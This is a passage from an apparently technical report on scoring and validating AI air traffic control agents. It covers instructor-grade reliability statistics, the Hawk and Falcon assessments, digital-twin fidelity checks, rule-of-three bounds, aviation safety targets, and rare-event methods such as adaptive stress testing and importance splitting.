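Carvell and colleagues tested whether different instructors would give the same grades, using replays of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven college instructors graded each run independently. The mean Spearman's rho was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64.

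Spearman's rho compares two instructors. Each instructor's grades put the n runs in order, and d is the difference between the two ranks of a given run. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two instructors rank five runs the same way, except that each one's best run is the other's third best. Then Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. On average, pairs of Bluebird instructors disagreed about that much.

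Kendall's W takes all m instructors together. The scorer adds up the ranks that each run received. If the instructors agree, the best run has a very low total and the worst a very high one, but if they don't, the totals are all similar. With S as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when the instructors agree perfectly. If m instructors graded at random, W would average 1/m, or 0.14 for seven instructors, so its practical minimum is above zero.

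Without ties, the mean rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of instructors, so the two statistics count as one piece of evidence. For seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58, almost exactly the published figure.

Carvell and colleagues also shuffled the instructors' scores many times to see how much agreement chance would produce. The real figures were far higher, but this test is easy to pass. With seven instructors and 19 runs, a mean rho of only about 0.1 would usually be enough.

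An agreement of 0.59 makes one instructor's grades moderately reliable, and averaging the grades of a panel raises the reliability to a good level because individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k instructors' grades as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the agreement between two instructors. With r at 0.59, the reliability is 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven.

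These figures also limit how closely any computed score can correlate with the grades. Even a perfect measure of a run's quality would correlate with them at only about the square root of their reliability, which is 0.77 for a single instructor and 0.95 for the average of seven. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore close to the maximum for one instructor's grades but well below it for the panel's average.

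The instructors rated agents about as consistently as they rated trainees. But they all teach at the same college and could all miss the same problems, which a study of agreement among them can't detect.

### The trials of Hawk and Falcon

Hawk, the rules-based agent, and Falcon, the optimiser, took the assessment in January 2025. Hawk's designers then revised its rules, and it took the assessment again in August.

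| Agent and trial | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent has passed. In January both scored above the lowest grade in every competency, but NATS expects trainees to get nearly full marks in each exercise.

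The differences between the agents follow from how they work. Falcon treats each aircraft's exit conditions as constraints that a plan must satisfy, and it had perfect grades for coordination. Hawk had no such guarantee. Three aircraft missed their exit levels across two of its three January runs, one by so much that it affected two other sectors above. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make this aircraft circle while it changed height, which a controller could have done. But Hawk did better than Falcon at controlling, because its designers built its rules from interviews with controllers.

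The written comments helped the designers improve Hawk. In January the assessor found its plans short-term and not always "fully developed". The designers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August the assessor described it doing both. Every aircraft also left at its agreed level.

The improvement is real, but the August grades may overstate Hawk's ability somewhat. Both rounds appear to have used the same three test exercises. Hawk had not practised on them, but its designers had read detailed reports of what went wrong in them. Fresh exercises would better show whether the new rules work in general. Each round also covered only 90 minutes of traffic, with one instructor's report for each run.

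In a 2025 article on the project, CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers, attributed an early failure to processing power instead of the agent's "method and logic". It said the team would improve the code and test the agent again. Slow computing could make clearances late, but it doesn't explain Hawk's results, since Hawk's grades rose after a change in its rules.

### No losses of separation, and still unsafe

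The safety grades are the most important result for anyone computing a score. Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, yet the assessor failed it on safety because in "multiple scenarios" it had not ensured separation. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but the assessor recorded six failures to ensure it and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk apparently tried to repair by issuing headings afterwards.

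Neither agent had a loss, so a score that counted losses would have given both full marks for safety. A hard failure gate on losses would also have passed them, as would any measure of severity. Giving safety more weight would not have helped, because the penalty would still have been zero.

The simulated check for ensured separation might have caught these faults. A scorer with Hawk's logs could find out by running the check on every clearance and seeing whether it flags the same seven as the assessor. If it missed some, the assessor could explain what it had left out. If it flagged fifty more, either the range of climb rates and delays would be too wide or the instructor would have overlooked something.

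Such a comparison would be more informative than a correlation with the overall grades. The loss count is always zero in runs without losses, so it can't correlate with the grades across those runs.

### What the FAA found

The FAA carried out the full comparison of computed measures with expert grades in 1997. Manning (2000) reports in *Measuring Air Traffic Controller Performance in a High-Fidelity Simulation* that 107 qualified controllers from 14 American centres came to Oklahoma City for two and a half days and worked through seven graded exercises in a fictional sector. Fourteen experienced controllers and instructors observed them. After each exercise, an observer marked the controller out of seven, overall and on separate skills, and totalled a checklist of mistakes.

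The analysis used the hardest exercise, which had 33 aircraft, and the 104 controllers with complete data. It tested how well different sets of measures predicted the observer's overall mark.

| Measures | Multiple correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Five computer measures | 0.32 | 10% |
| Computer measures and a count of tasks left unfinished | 0.41 | 17% |
| Observers' counts of the two most serious mistakes | 0.61 | 37% |
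| Observers' counts of six kinds of mistake | 0.66 | 43% |
| Computer measures and all six counts | 0.71 | 50% |

The five computer measures were keyboard entries, errors in those entries, heading changes, altitude changes, and losses of separation that the software detected. On their own, they explained only 5% or 6% of the variation, after adjusting for the slight fit that any five measures would have to 104 people by chance. Adding the counts of mistakes raised the figure to 50%.

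Part of that gain came from the scoring procedure, which made the counts likely to predict the marks. The same observer filled in the checklist and gave the overall mark, and the observers had agreed that one serious separation error limited the separation mark to 2 out of 7 and two limited it to 1.

The computer also recorded positions only once a minute, so it could miss a loss lasting 28 seconds, like the one in the slow climb described earlier. It found an average of 0.12 losses per run, after the researchers excluded a group of arrivals that the software handled wrongly. The observers counted an average of 0.78 errors. Their rules required them to count any clearance that did not provide positive separation without radar, even if the controller corrected it before the aircraft came close. That requirement is very close to the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed, and the computer had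 no measure for it.

Manning cites an earlier analysis in which observers missed some separation errors that the computer found. The 1997 results are good evidence that counting headings and keystrokes does not measure how well someone controls traffic, but much weaker evidence about what a scorer could do with a complete modern log.

Boone and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of computers in 1980. When two instructors watched the same student independently, they agreed on only about 30% of the errors they recorded. Sometimes one instructor missed an event, and sometimes both saw it but labelled it differently. Each instructor also rated every student's potential to become a fully qualified radar controller. Error marks and a general assessment together predicted this rating with a correlation of 0.45. Replacing the error marks with computer measures lowered the correlation only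 slightly, to 0.43.

The two results are easier to reconcile given how reliable the instructors were. Counts of mistakes add little if instructors can't agree on what a mistake is. The rating of potential had a reliability of only about 0.25, so no measure could predict it well. In 1997 the observers trained for about three weeks. They graded each other, watched performances with deliberate errors and wrote a rulebook for doubtful cases.

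A later FAA study, *Investigating the Validity of Performance and Objective Workload Evaluation Research (POWER)* (Manning, Mills and colleagues, 2001), involved less preparation. In it, 16 instructors graded replays of eight 20-minute recordings of real traffic from the Kansas City centre. The reliability of their marks was 0.77, or 0.86 without two instructors whose marks ran contrary to many of the others'. The 0.77 is higher than Bluebird's 0.59, but it is the reliability of the average mark from all 16 instructors. The Spearman–Brown formula can convert each figure to the reliability of a single instructor.

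| Study | Instructors per run | Published figure | Approximate figure for one instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, 1997 exercises | 2, after three weeks' training | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Manning and colleagues, 2001 | 16, with much less training | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Carvell and colleagues, 2026 | At least 7 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

These differences probably have other causes besides training. The Kansas City recordings showed qualified controllers doing routine work, so the runs differed little in quality and gave raters fewer clear differences to agree on. Bluebird mixed trainees with prototype agents, which are easier to tell apart. The instructors in 2001 also couldn't hear some of the conversations between controllers.

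The 2001 study then compared measures from the recordings with the instructors' marks, and the results show the risk of relying on small samples. Only the number of conflict alerts on the controller's screen correlated significantly with the average mark. The correlation was 0.83, with more alerts going with better marks, so a score based on it would reward an agent for setting off alerts, which few people would want. Busier traffic also went with more alerts, which may explain the result. The result could also be chance, because the study computed 260 correlations from eight recordings, and about 13 of those would pass the usual significance test by luck.

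### Do instructors mark down unfamiliar methods?

Instructors teach particular techniques, and an agent could find a different one that is just as safe. If instructors marked that technique down, agents trained on a score fitted to those grades would learn to imitate people without becoming any safer.

Some evidence supports this worry. De Jong and Borst, in *Determining Air Traffic Controller Proficiency*, argue that instructors' assessments are biased by their own ways of working. Carvell and colleagues say that Falcon's solutions were less like the techniques taught at the college, because it looks for highly optimised paths. Kent and colleagues plan to have instructors judge their agent Mallard partly on "human-likeness", which would count against a new method however safe it was. Procter and colleagues found that controllers may not trust even a safe agent if the way it controls traffic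 departs from their standards.

A bad impression in one area can also affect the grades in others. In the 1997 exercises, the marks for seven supposedly separate skills correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97, so together they reflected something close to a single overall opinion. An instructor who finds an agent's turns odd might mark it down for safety as well.

De Jong and Borst propose assessing trainees without instructors' opinions. In data from a simulation experiment with course participants and professional controllers, they found eight objective measures that sorted people into two stable groups by expertise. A trainee's distance from the expert group then indicates how much the trainee still has to improve. This removes the instructor's taste, but it does not solve the problem for agents. An agent with a new method could be far from the expert group simply because no professional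 works that way.

The reply to the objection is strongest for safety, because whether separation was ensured depends on winds, climb rates and pilot delays, not on what an instructor is used to. Falcon failed to ensure separation, and would have failed even if its paths had looked ordinary. American controllers, at least, are also used to variety. Manning notes that one may solve a conflict with speed, another with height or heading, and a third by waiting, and that the FAA encourages them to use their own techniques.

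The objection applies more strongly to the grades for controlling, where "recognisable" and "good" are harder to separate. Familiar methods are useful because a controller who has to take over from an agent needs to understand quickly what it was doing. But using unfamiliar methods is a different fault from putting aircraft at risk, and a score should record the two separately.

For each mark they deduct, instructors can write down what could have gone wrong and under what conditions. The scorer can then simulate those conditions. If no plausible wind, climb rate or delay brings the aircraft too close together, the instructor's objection was about style.

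### From grades to a better score

No later round of grades for Hawk or Falcon appears to have been published. Carvell and colleagues intend to develop numerical measures and test them against experts' feedback. The closest completed test of this kind is on radio language, where Chang and colleagues found that their geometric score matched controllers' ratings better than the conventional measure did. But that score measures whether a model understood a message, so the result does not show that a similar formula would work for clearances.

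A team doing the same for an agent should compare each part of the score with the matching competency, for instance the check for ensured separation with the safety grades. It should choose the weights on one set of runs and test them on another. It will also need more than 19 runs. If a score correlates with the grades at 0.7 over 19 runs, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.36 to 0.88. With 100 runs, the range narrows to 0.58 to 0.79.

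Longer runs would help too. Buckley, DeBaryshe and colleagues (1983), in *Methods and measurements in real-time air traffic control system simulation*, had controllers repeat one-hour exercises and concluded that each data point should cover at least four hours of control. Machine Basic Training uses an hour and a half. An instructor's written report contains more information than a few counts, so the assessment may not need four hours, but a computed score probably does.

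Mallard is due to take the assessment. Its safety grade will be especially informative because Mallard is already designed to check each plan in simulation. If instructors still find clearances that do not ensure separation, they will have found something the automatic check misses.

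## How much a set of simulated runs can show

A score that agrees well with expert controllers can still be weak evidence about safety in real airspace, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how closely the simulator matches reality and how many runs the score covers. Extra runs cannot make up for a poor simulator, because they only make the estimate of that simulator's behaviour more precise.

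### Comparing the twin with the college simulator

In Machine Basic Training, Bluebird's digital twin has to match the simulator at NATS' training college, so that each exercise contains the conflicts its designers intended. With recorded or live traffic, it has to match real flights. Researchers have checked these two kinds of match separately.

Pepper and colleagues replayed logged clearances from all 31 of the college's practice exercises in the twin and compared positions every six seconds. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times, issuing different clearances each time, so the comparison covers many ways of controlling the same traffic. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because they thought smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict. The average errors were well below both limits in every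 exercise.

Carvell and colleagues repeated the check on the three hidden exercises that Hawk and Falcon took, using college runs from November 2024 to June 2025.

| Test exercise | College runs | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100.0% | 0.25 miles | 10 ft |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 miles | 32 ft |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 miles | 37 ft |

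They manually inspected the aircraft outside the limits to confirm that none added or removed a conflict. They left out aircraft that never entered the sector and aircraft that received clearances the twin does not support.

This is good evidence that moving the exercises to the twin preserved them, but it is weaker support for a score that depends on exact distances. If two aircraft are each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions, the distance between them can be wrong by 5 miles, the entire required minimum. Typical errors are much smaller, but even a quarter of a mile for each aircraft could turn a distance of 5.3 miles into a loss of separation. A scorer should therefore treat results just above or just below the minimum as uncertain.

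The comparison is also between two simulators, so it cannot reveal a fault they share, such as aircraft that climb more predictably than real ones.

### Comparing the twin with real flights

Real flights are harder to copy because an aircraft's weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot's timing all affect its path, and radar shows none of them directly. The twin can produce either the single most likely path or many random ones, using a corrected version of the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), the industry's standard performance model.

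Pepper and colleagues tested the most likely path on Boeing 737-800s descending in the week beginning 1 July 2019. The 737-800 is the most common type in the London airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. The researchers gave both models the aircraft's real starting positions, routes and clearances, then compared the predictions with what the aircraft did.

| Average error in descent | Digital twin | BADA |
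|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 ft/min | 1,009 ft/min |

The twin's errors were 27% smaller for airspeed and 44% smaller for rate of descent, but the remaining error still matters for separation. A persistent error of 566 feet per minute would use up 1,000 feet of vertical separation in less than two minutes. In practice, errors vary during a descent and partly cancel.

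The test was also fairly easy. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives July to September 2019 as the period of the model's training data. The test week falls inside that period, so the training data may include some of the test flights. The wind data came from a reconstruction of past weather, which an agent working live would not have.

Anyone who scores thousands of runs needs the random paths as well, and these should vary as much as real ones do. Pepper and colleagues compared random 737-800 descents with real descents that they had kept out of the training data. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, they reported two distances between the simulated and real distributions:

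- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158. At the time when the two sets differed most, the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending was about 16 percentage points away from the share of real ones.
- The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds. This is the average amount by which the simulated times would have to move to match the real ones.

Neither number has an agreed pass mark. Keane and colleagues chose not to set one, and started by asking whether the distributions looked similar and whether new versions of the model improved on old ones.

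Both measures mostly reflect ordinary flights, but a failure that happens once in a million hours probably involves an unusual one. If one real descent in a thousand were extremely slow and the twin never produced such a descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would change by at most 0.001, which nobody would notice. The twin may already be missing some unusual flights. Keane and colleagues trained the model only on descents faster than 500 feet per minute, the minimum rate in UK airspace, and aim to keep emergency, military and police flights out of the data. These choices are sensible for modelling normal traffic, but they remove some of the cases most needed for a safety test.

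### What the assurance case covers

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a broad claim about a system to specific evidence. Engineers have used them for decades in safety-critical work, and Keane and colleagues are building one for the twin. Its main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are training and testing agents.

Four arguments support the claim, covering the quality of the data, how the twin represents it, the accuracy of the predicted paths, and the twin's connection to agents. Each argument depends on the one before it. For example, the researchers compare predicted paths with the twin's own replay of a flight, so a good match is useful only if the replay matches the radar data.

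Each line of argument breaks down into narrower claims, such as that the random paths capture the variation in descents by 737-800s. For each one, the case lists the evidence, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for choosing it. The case then has to cover other common aircraft types, as well as climbs and cruising flight, in the same way.

This is laborious, but it exposes limitations. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that take effect later. It treats "speed 250 knots or greater" as "speed 250 knots". Someone testing an agent in a sector where controllers often use holding patterns would know from this list that the twin is unsuitable for now.

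Keane and colleagues write that they "do not yet claim" to have assured the twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. The case covers accuracy and fidelity, not safety. For operational use, they would expect stricter thresholds, a deliberate search for ways the system can fail, and measures of bad outcomes instead of averages.

The largest omission for scoring is how the twin and an agent behave together. Keane and colleagues assume that each can be assured separately, but acknowledge that the two together could behave in ways that separate tests would not predict.

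Suppose, for example, that the twin's climb rates are correct on average, but one aircraft in fifty climbs much too fast. If an agent chose clearances without using the twin's predictions, the error would affect about one climb in fifty. But an agent that uses the twin to search for efficient clearances will pick the over-fast climbs more often, because they appear to offer a quick way past other traffic. The twin could pass a test of its average error even though the agent chose the clearances most likely to fail with real aircraft.

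A scorer can look for this problem by measuring the twin's error on the kinds of clearance the agent prefers. To do this, the scorer finds recorded flights in which human controllers issued similar clearances and checks whether those aircraft climbed as the twin predicts.

### Replayed traffic and closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the agent's clearances change where the aircraft go, and the agent then has to deal with the result. In a replay, aircraft follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. Replay is useful for checking a simulator because the real outcome is known, but it cannot show how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

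The British digital twin runs the agent's own sectors in a closed loop, while aircraft that have not yet entered those sectors follow historical or live data.

Replayed aircraft carry on as recorded whatever the agent does, which can make the agent look worse than it is. Suppose it sends an aircraft into the next sector 2,000 feet too low. A controller there would move other aircraft out of the way, but the replay doesn't include that response, so the log may show a loss of separation that the controller would have prevented.

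Using recorded traffic can also make an agent look better than it is. On the day of the recording, the human controller may have asked a neighbouring sector to slow an arriving aircraft or deliver it at a different level. The agent benefits from this request although it would not have made it itself. And if the agent handles traffic so badly that a neighbouring controller would start refusing its aircraft, the recording contains no such refusal.

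Scorers should therefore report conflicts with replayed aircraft separately from conflicts between two aircraft that the agent controls. The twin also allows them to put people in charge of the neighbouring sectors, but people can work only in real time. Other agents could control those sectors at high speed, but then the score would depend partly on how those agents behave.

### The rule of three

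The number of runs is easier to reason about. Suppose an agent causes losses of separation at an average rate of λ per hour, and that each loss is independent of the others. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no losses) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or 2.996. The bound is therefore

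λ ≈ 3/T

If no loss of separation occurs in T hours of simulation, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the loss rate at about 3/T per hour. Falcon's assessment consisted of three half-hour runs without a loss, so T is 1.5 hours and the bound is 2 per hour. The runs rule out only higher rates, which would make an agent unusable.

Hawk also had no losses in its three runs in January or its three in August. These don't count as six runs of the same agent, because its designers changed its rules in between. The count of runs restarts from zero after every change that could affect safety.

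| Runs without a loss | Hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 half-hours | 1.5 | 2 per hour |
| 1,000 half-hours | 500 | 1 in about 170 hours |
| 1 million half-hours | 500,000 | 1 in about 170,000 hours |
| 60 million half-hours | 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours |

A thousand simulated half-hours with no loss of separation, the example used earlier, are therefore compatible with one loss about every 170 hours. A sector open for 16 hours a day would accumulate 170 hours in less than two weeks.

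With a single loss, the bound becomes about 4.7/T, so the agent needs nearly 60% more hours to support the same claim. The scorer should set the number of hours beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

The rule also assumes that the hours are independent, and repeating an exercise does not necessarily add independent hours. Aircraft performance in the college exercises has no random variation. If an agent's decisions have none either, a thousand repeats of one exercise under the same conditions provide no more independent hours than a single run.

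Randomizing winds and climb rates makes simulated runs more informative, but only about the traffic patterns that the exercises contain. NATS has 12 versions of the assessment for trainees. Suppose an agent fails only in a kind of traffic pattern that occurs in one exercise in a hundred. Twelve exercises chosen at random would miss that pattern 89% of the time, no matter how often each exercise was run.

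### Computing power and missing events

Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that an agent loses separation less than once in 10 million hours. The rule of three requires 30 million hours without a loss, or more than 3,400 years of continuous operation. Simulating those hours at 200 times real time would take 150,000 hours of computing, which 1,000 machines could finish in about six days.

That estimate is optimistic, because the twin reaches 200 times real time only in its simplest scenarios. At 50 times, its usual speed for a single sector, the same work takes 25 days. Agents also add computing time, especially one like Mallard that runs its own simulations. Even so, an organisation that could afford to automate a control centre could probably pay for this much computing.

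It is much harder to know whether the simulator contains the events that would cause a failure. Suppose that once in 100,000 hours a pilot follows an instruction meant for another aircraft, and the agent handles this badly one time in ten. This alone would cause one failure every million hours, ten times the rate that the simulation appeared to rule out. If simulated pilots never make this mistake, the problem will not appear in 30 million hours of simulation or in any longer run.

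The twin can include some unusual events, such as a pilot misunderstanding a clearance, but Pepper and colleagues say that people still have to set up radio failures, loss of cabin pressure and aircraft entering airspace without permission by hand. Somebody has to think of each event, decide how it unfolds and estimate how often it happens. A tenfold error in the estimated frequency can matter more than a tenfold increase in the number of runs.

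Real flights can expose some of what a simulator lacks. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how engineers validate cockpit collision avoidance systems, describes 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft during the development of one such system. The developers used the results to correct their simulation models, though 279 encounters were too few to establish a very low failure rate.

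### Official safety targets

One in 10 million hours is a round number chosen for the example. Official targets are stricter, and they count different things.

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) sets requirements for assessing risk before changes to air traffic management. Replacing a controller's decisions with an agent's would clearly be such a change. *Quantitative Safety Levels* gives the overall European target as at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents with a direct air traffic management contribution per flight hour, or about one in 65 million flight hours.

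Countries can also work out their own targets from past accidents. *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima*, guidance from EUROCONTROL, first multiplies the annual number of accidents by the share to which air traffic management directly contributed, then accounts for the expected number of flight hours.

The International Civil Aviation Organization has a separate target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for mid-air collisions between aircraft en route. The target applies to each dimension of separation (along the route, to the side and vertically).

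A flight hour is one aircraft flying for one hour, so a sector with ten aircraft accumulates ten flight hours every hour. By the rule of three, supporting the overall European target would take about 194 million flight hours without an accident, or 19.4 million hours of running this sector. If each machine simulated the sector at 50 times real time, 1,000 machines would need about 16 days.

But these targets are for accidents, whereas a simulator of air traffic control normally records losses of separation, most of which do not end in a collision. To estimate the accident rate from those losses, a scorer has to estimate how often a loss becomes a near mid-air collision (usually defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and how often a near mid-air collision becomes a collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* puts the second probability below one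 in ten. Each estimate adds uncertainty that the rule of three does not include.

An agent would also need to do better than the overall target, because that target covers all of air traffic management, including radar, radio and procedures, and the agent could account for only part of the permitted risk.

An agent that meets a target might still reduce safety. The review puts the rate of mid-air collisions for small private and other general aviation aircraft in the United States at about one in 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jet transports. That implies roughly one collision in 640 million flight hours for jets. Showing by direct simulation that an agent is no worse than that would take about 1.9 billion flight hours without a collision.

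### Generating scenarios

Random traffic rarely produces dangerous situations, so researchers have looked for ways to create more of them. The most direct way is to generate scenarios that contain particular conflicts.

*AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to generate traffic scenarios. Its software first turns a sector's routes into a network of points 20 miles apart. A person describes the traffic in words, for example two aircraft crossing while a third climbs through their levels. The language model sets each aircraft's entry time, route and whether it is fast or slow. The software then moves the aircraft along the network and counts the pairs that come too close, so that it can report any mistakes to the model.

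One study tested 14 language models on ten artificial sectors. One task was to place 30 aircraft so that no pair came close enough to need a controller's attention. Random placement produced an average of 28.4 such pairs, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for GPT-5. Producing an exact number of such pairs was harder, and most of the models did little better than chance. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so writing scenarios that meet a specification is unlikely to remain the difficult part.

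The method does not give a probability of failure. If an agent fails in 3 of 1,000 generated scenarios, nobody can convert this into failures per hour without knowing how often similar traffic occurs in reality. The network is also coarse. A conflict on it means only that two aircraft come within about 20 miles, so the full simulator is needed to determine whether they would come within 5. Gould and colleagues left unexpected events, holding patterns and trials with controllers to future work.

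Encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, do supply probabilities. Engineers use them to test cockpit collision avoidance. They find close encounters in radar recordings, measure speeds, heights and turns, and fit a model that preserves the relationships between these measurements, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. To generate a new encounter, the model samples a starting position and then moves both aircraft forward one step at a time. One set of American models used nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States.

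These models helped engineers compare ACAS X, a collision avoidance system, with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results from about 6 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was about 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. These probabilities are per encounter, so they are far higher than a rate per flight hour would be.

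Using the same models unchanged for an air traffic control agent would be wrong, because human controllers were already keeping aircraft apart in the recordings, and their decisions shaped which encounters occurred. An agent that replaces the controller would produce different encounters, possibly including kinds absent from the recordings.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for combinations of wind, climb rate and pilot behaviour that cause failures, rather than waiting for them to arise by chance. It favours likely combinations, since almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once.

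For an air traffic control agent, the search could work like this:

1. The scorer defines a failure, such as a loss of separation, and lists what can vary, with a probability for each variation.
2. The search algorithm chooses the variations for the first few seconds, and the agent responds as usual.
3. This continues until a failure occurs or the run ends.
4. The algorithm receives a reward for the run and uses it to choose better variations next time.

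The reward has three parts. A failure earns a large bonus. A run without a failure loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed, so a near miss scores higher than a run with wide separation. At each step, the algorithm also adds the logarithm of the probability of what it chose, so less likely events lower the reward more. A failure caused by a slow climb and a short pilot delay therefore earns more than one that requires a pilot to turn suddenly towards another aircraft.

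The adaptive stress testing algorithm does not need access to the simulator's internal workings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that, for ACAS X, the algorithm chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead of controlling every variable. This approach would suit an air traffic control agent whose developers did not want to disclose its code.

Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X supplied by the FAA. They searched each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for a near mid-air collision, and 18 of the encounters contained one. In several of those 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the system's first instruction. The developers received the results while they were still improving the system.

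The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then searched for ways to cause it. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe either. Lee and colleagues point out that when a search finds no failure, either none is possible from that starting point or the algorithm has missed it. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, so the search could not find failures that depended on a sensor error or a disobedient pilot.

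They also describe a version that compares two systems by running both on the same random seeds and looking for cases where only one fails. This could be the most useful form for an agent that changes as often as Hawk, because it would show whether an update has introduced a fault.

Applying either version to a whole sector would be considerably harder. The ACAS X searches covered two or three aircraft for at most 50 steps. A half-hour run has 300 radar updates and perhaps fifteen aircraft, so there are vastly more possible combinations. The method does work with different kinds of agent. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues used it in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* to find gaps in sensor data and changes in wording that made language models drive badly in a simulator.

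Formal methods can show more than simulated runs because they use mathematical proof, which can cover every possibility in a model of the system. But Lee and colleagues note that these methods become impractical for large systems, so engineers usually apply them to a simplified version or to one part.

### Estimating very small probabilities

A search for failures shows what can go wrong, but a regulator also wants to know how often. Importance sampling is one way to estimate this without billions of runs. The scorer makes dangerous conditions more common, then gives each resulting failure less weight. If slow climbs are 100 times as common in the simulation as in reality, each failure caused by one counts as a hundredth of a failure. Choosing which conditions to make more common is difficult, and a poor choice can miss the main cause of failure and produce an estimate that is much too low.

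Importance splitting leaves the conditions alone and concentrates on runs that are already heading towards trouble. The scorer defines a series of levels, each closer to failure than the last. For air traffic, the levels could use the share of the required separation that the aircraft keep, starting at 400% and ending at 100%, below which separation is lost. The probability of failure is then a product:

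P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Suppose there are six stages including the failure itself, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next.

1. The scorer starts 1,000 runs, and 100 of them reach the first level.
2. The simulator saves the state of each of these runs at the moment it reaches the level.
3. It makes ten copies of each saved state and continues them with new random winds, delays and climb rates.
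4. About 100 of these 1,000 copies reach the next level, and the process repeats.

After six stages the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one failure in a million runs, based on only about 6,000 full or partial simulated runs. In ideal conditions the estimate would typically be within about 25% of the true value. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 18 million runs to be as precise.

Researchers have applied this idea to air traffic for some time. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) uses one form of it and cites earlier work on collision risk in free flight, a proposed system in which crews would keep their own aircraft apart. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) combines splitting with a series of increasingly accurate models. It concentrates the simulation on cases near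 the boundary of failure, since models of different accuracy classify all the others the same way. For air traffic, the roughest model could use straight paths and the most accurate could be the full twin.

Splitting needs a simulator with random variation. In the college exercises, ten copies of the same state would all produce the same flight paths. Splitting also works badly when failures happen without warning. Suppose an agent's software stops responding once in a million runs, while all the aircraft are still far apart. That run looks like any other in the earlier levels, so splitting is no more likely to find it than ordinary simulation. If all the surviving copies come from two or three original runs, they may also show only one way of failing and miss a more common one.

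The precision of the result can be misleading too. If the estimate is one in a million, plus or minus 25%, the 25% covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If slow climbs are half as common in the twin as in real traffic, and a failure requires two at once, the estimate is too low by a factor of four.

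## Failures that a score computed afterwards does not catch

An offline score can miss a failure in live operation because it arrives too late to prevent the failure or because the tests behind it never included that kind of failure. A faster score would fix the delay, but it would still miss anything nobody had thought to test or measure.

### The time available to act

Suppose an agent controls real aircraft for 30 minutes and the scorer processes the log at the end. If two aircraft lose separation in minute 5, the scorer detects the loss 25 minutes later, when an airliner flying at 480 knots has covered another 200 nautical miles.

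The result can't help the two aircraft, but it may still lead someone to withdraw the agent before its next session. Before an agent enters service, that is all anyone expects of a score.

To keep two aircraft apart, a controller or an automated system has to notice the conflict, choose a clearance and transmit it. The pilot then has to respond, and the pilot's aircraft has to move far enough. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* divides this sequence into the controller's reaction time, the pilot's response time and the time to complete the manoeuvre. It measures the manoeuvre time from the controller's instruction, so adding all three times counts the pilot's delay twice.

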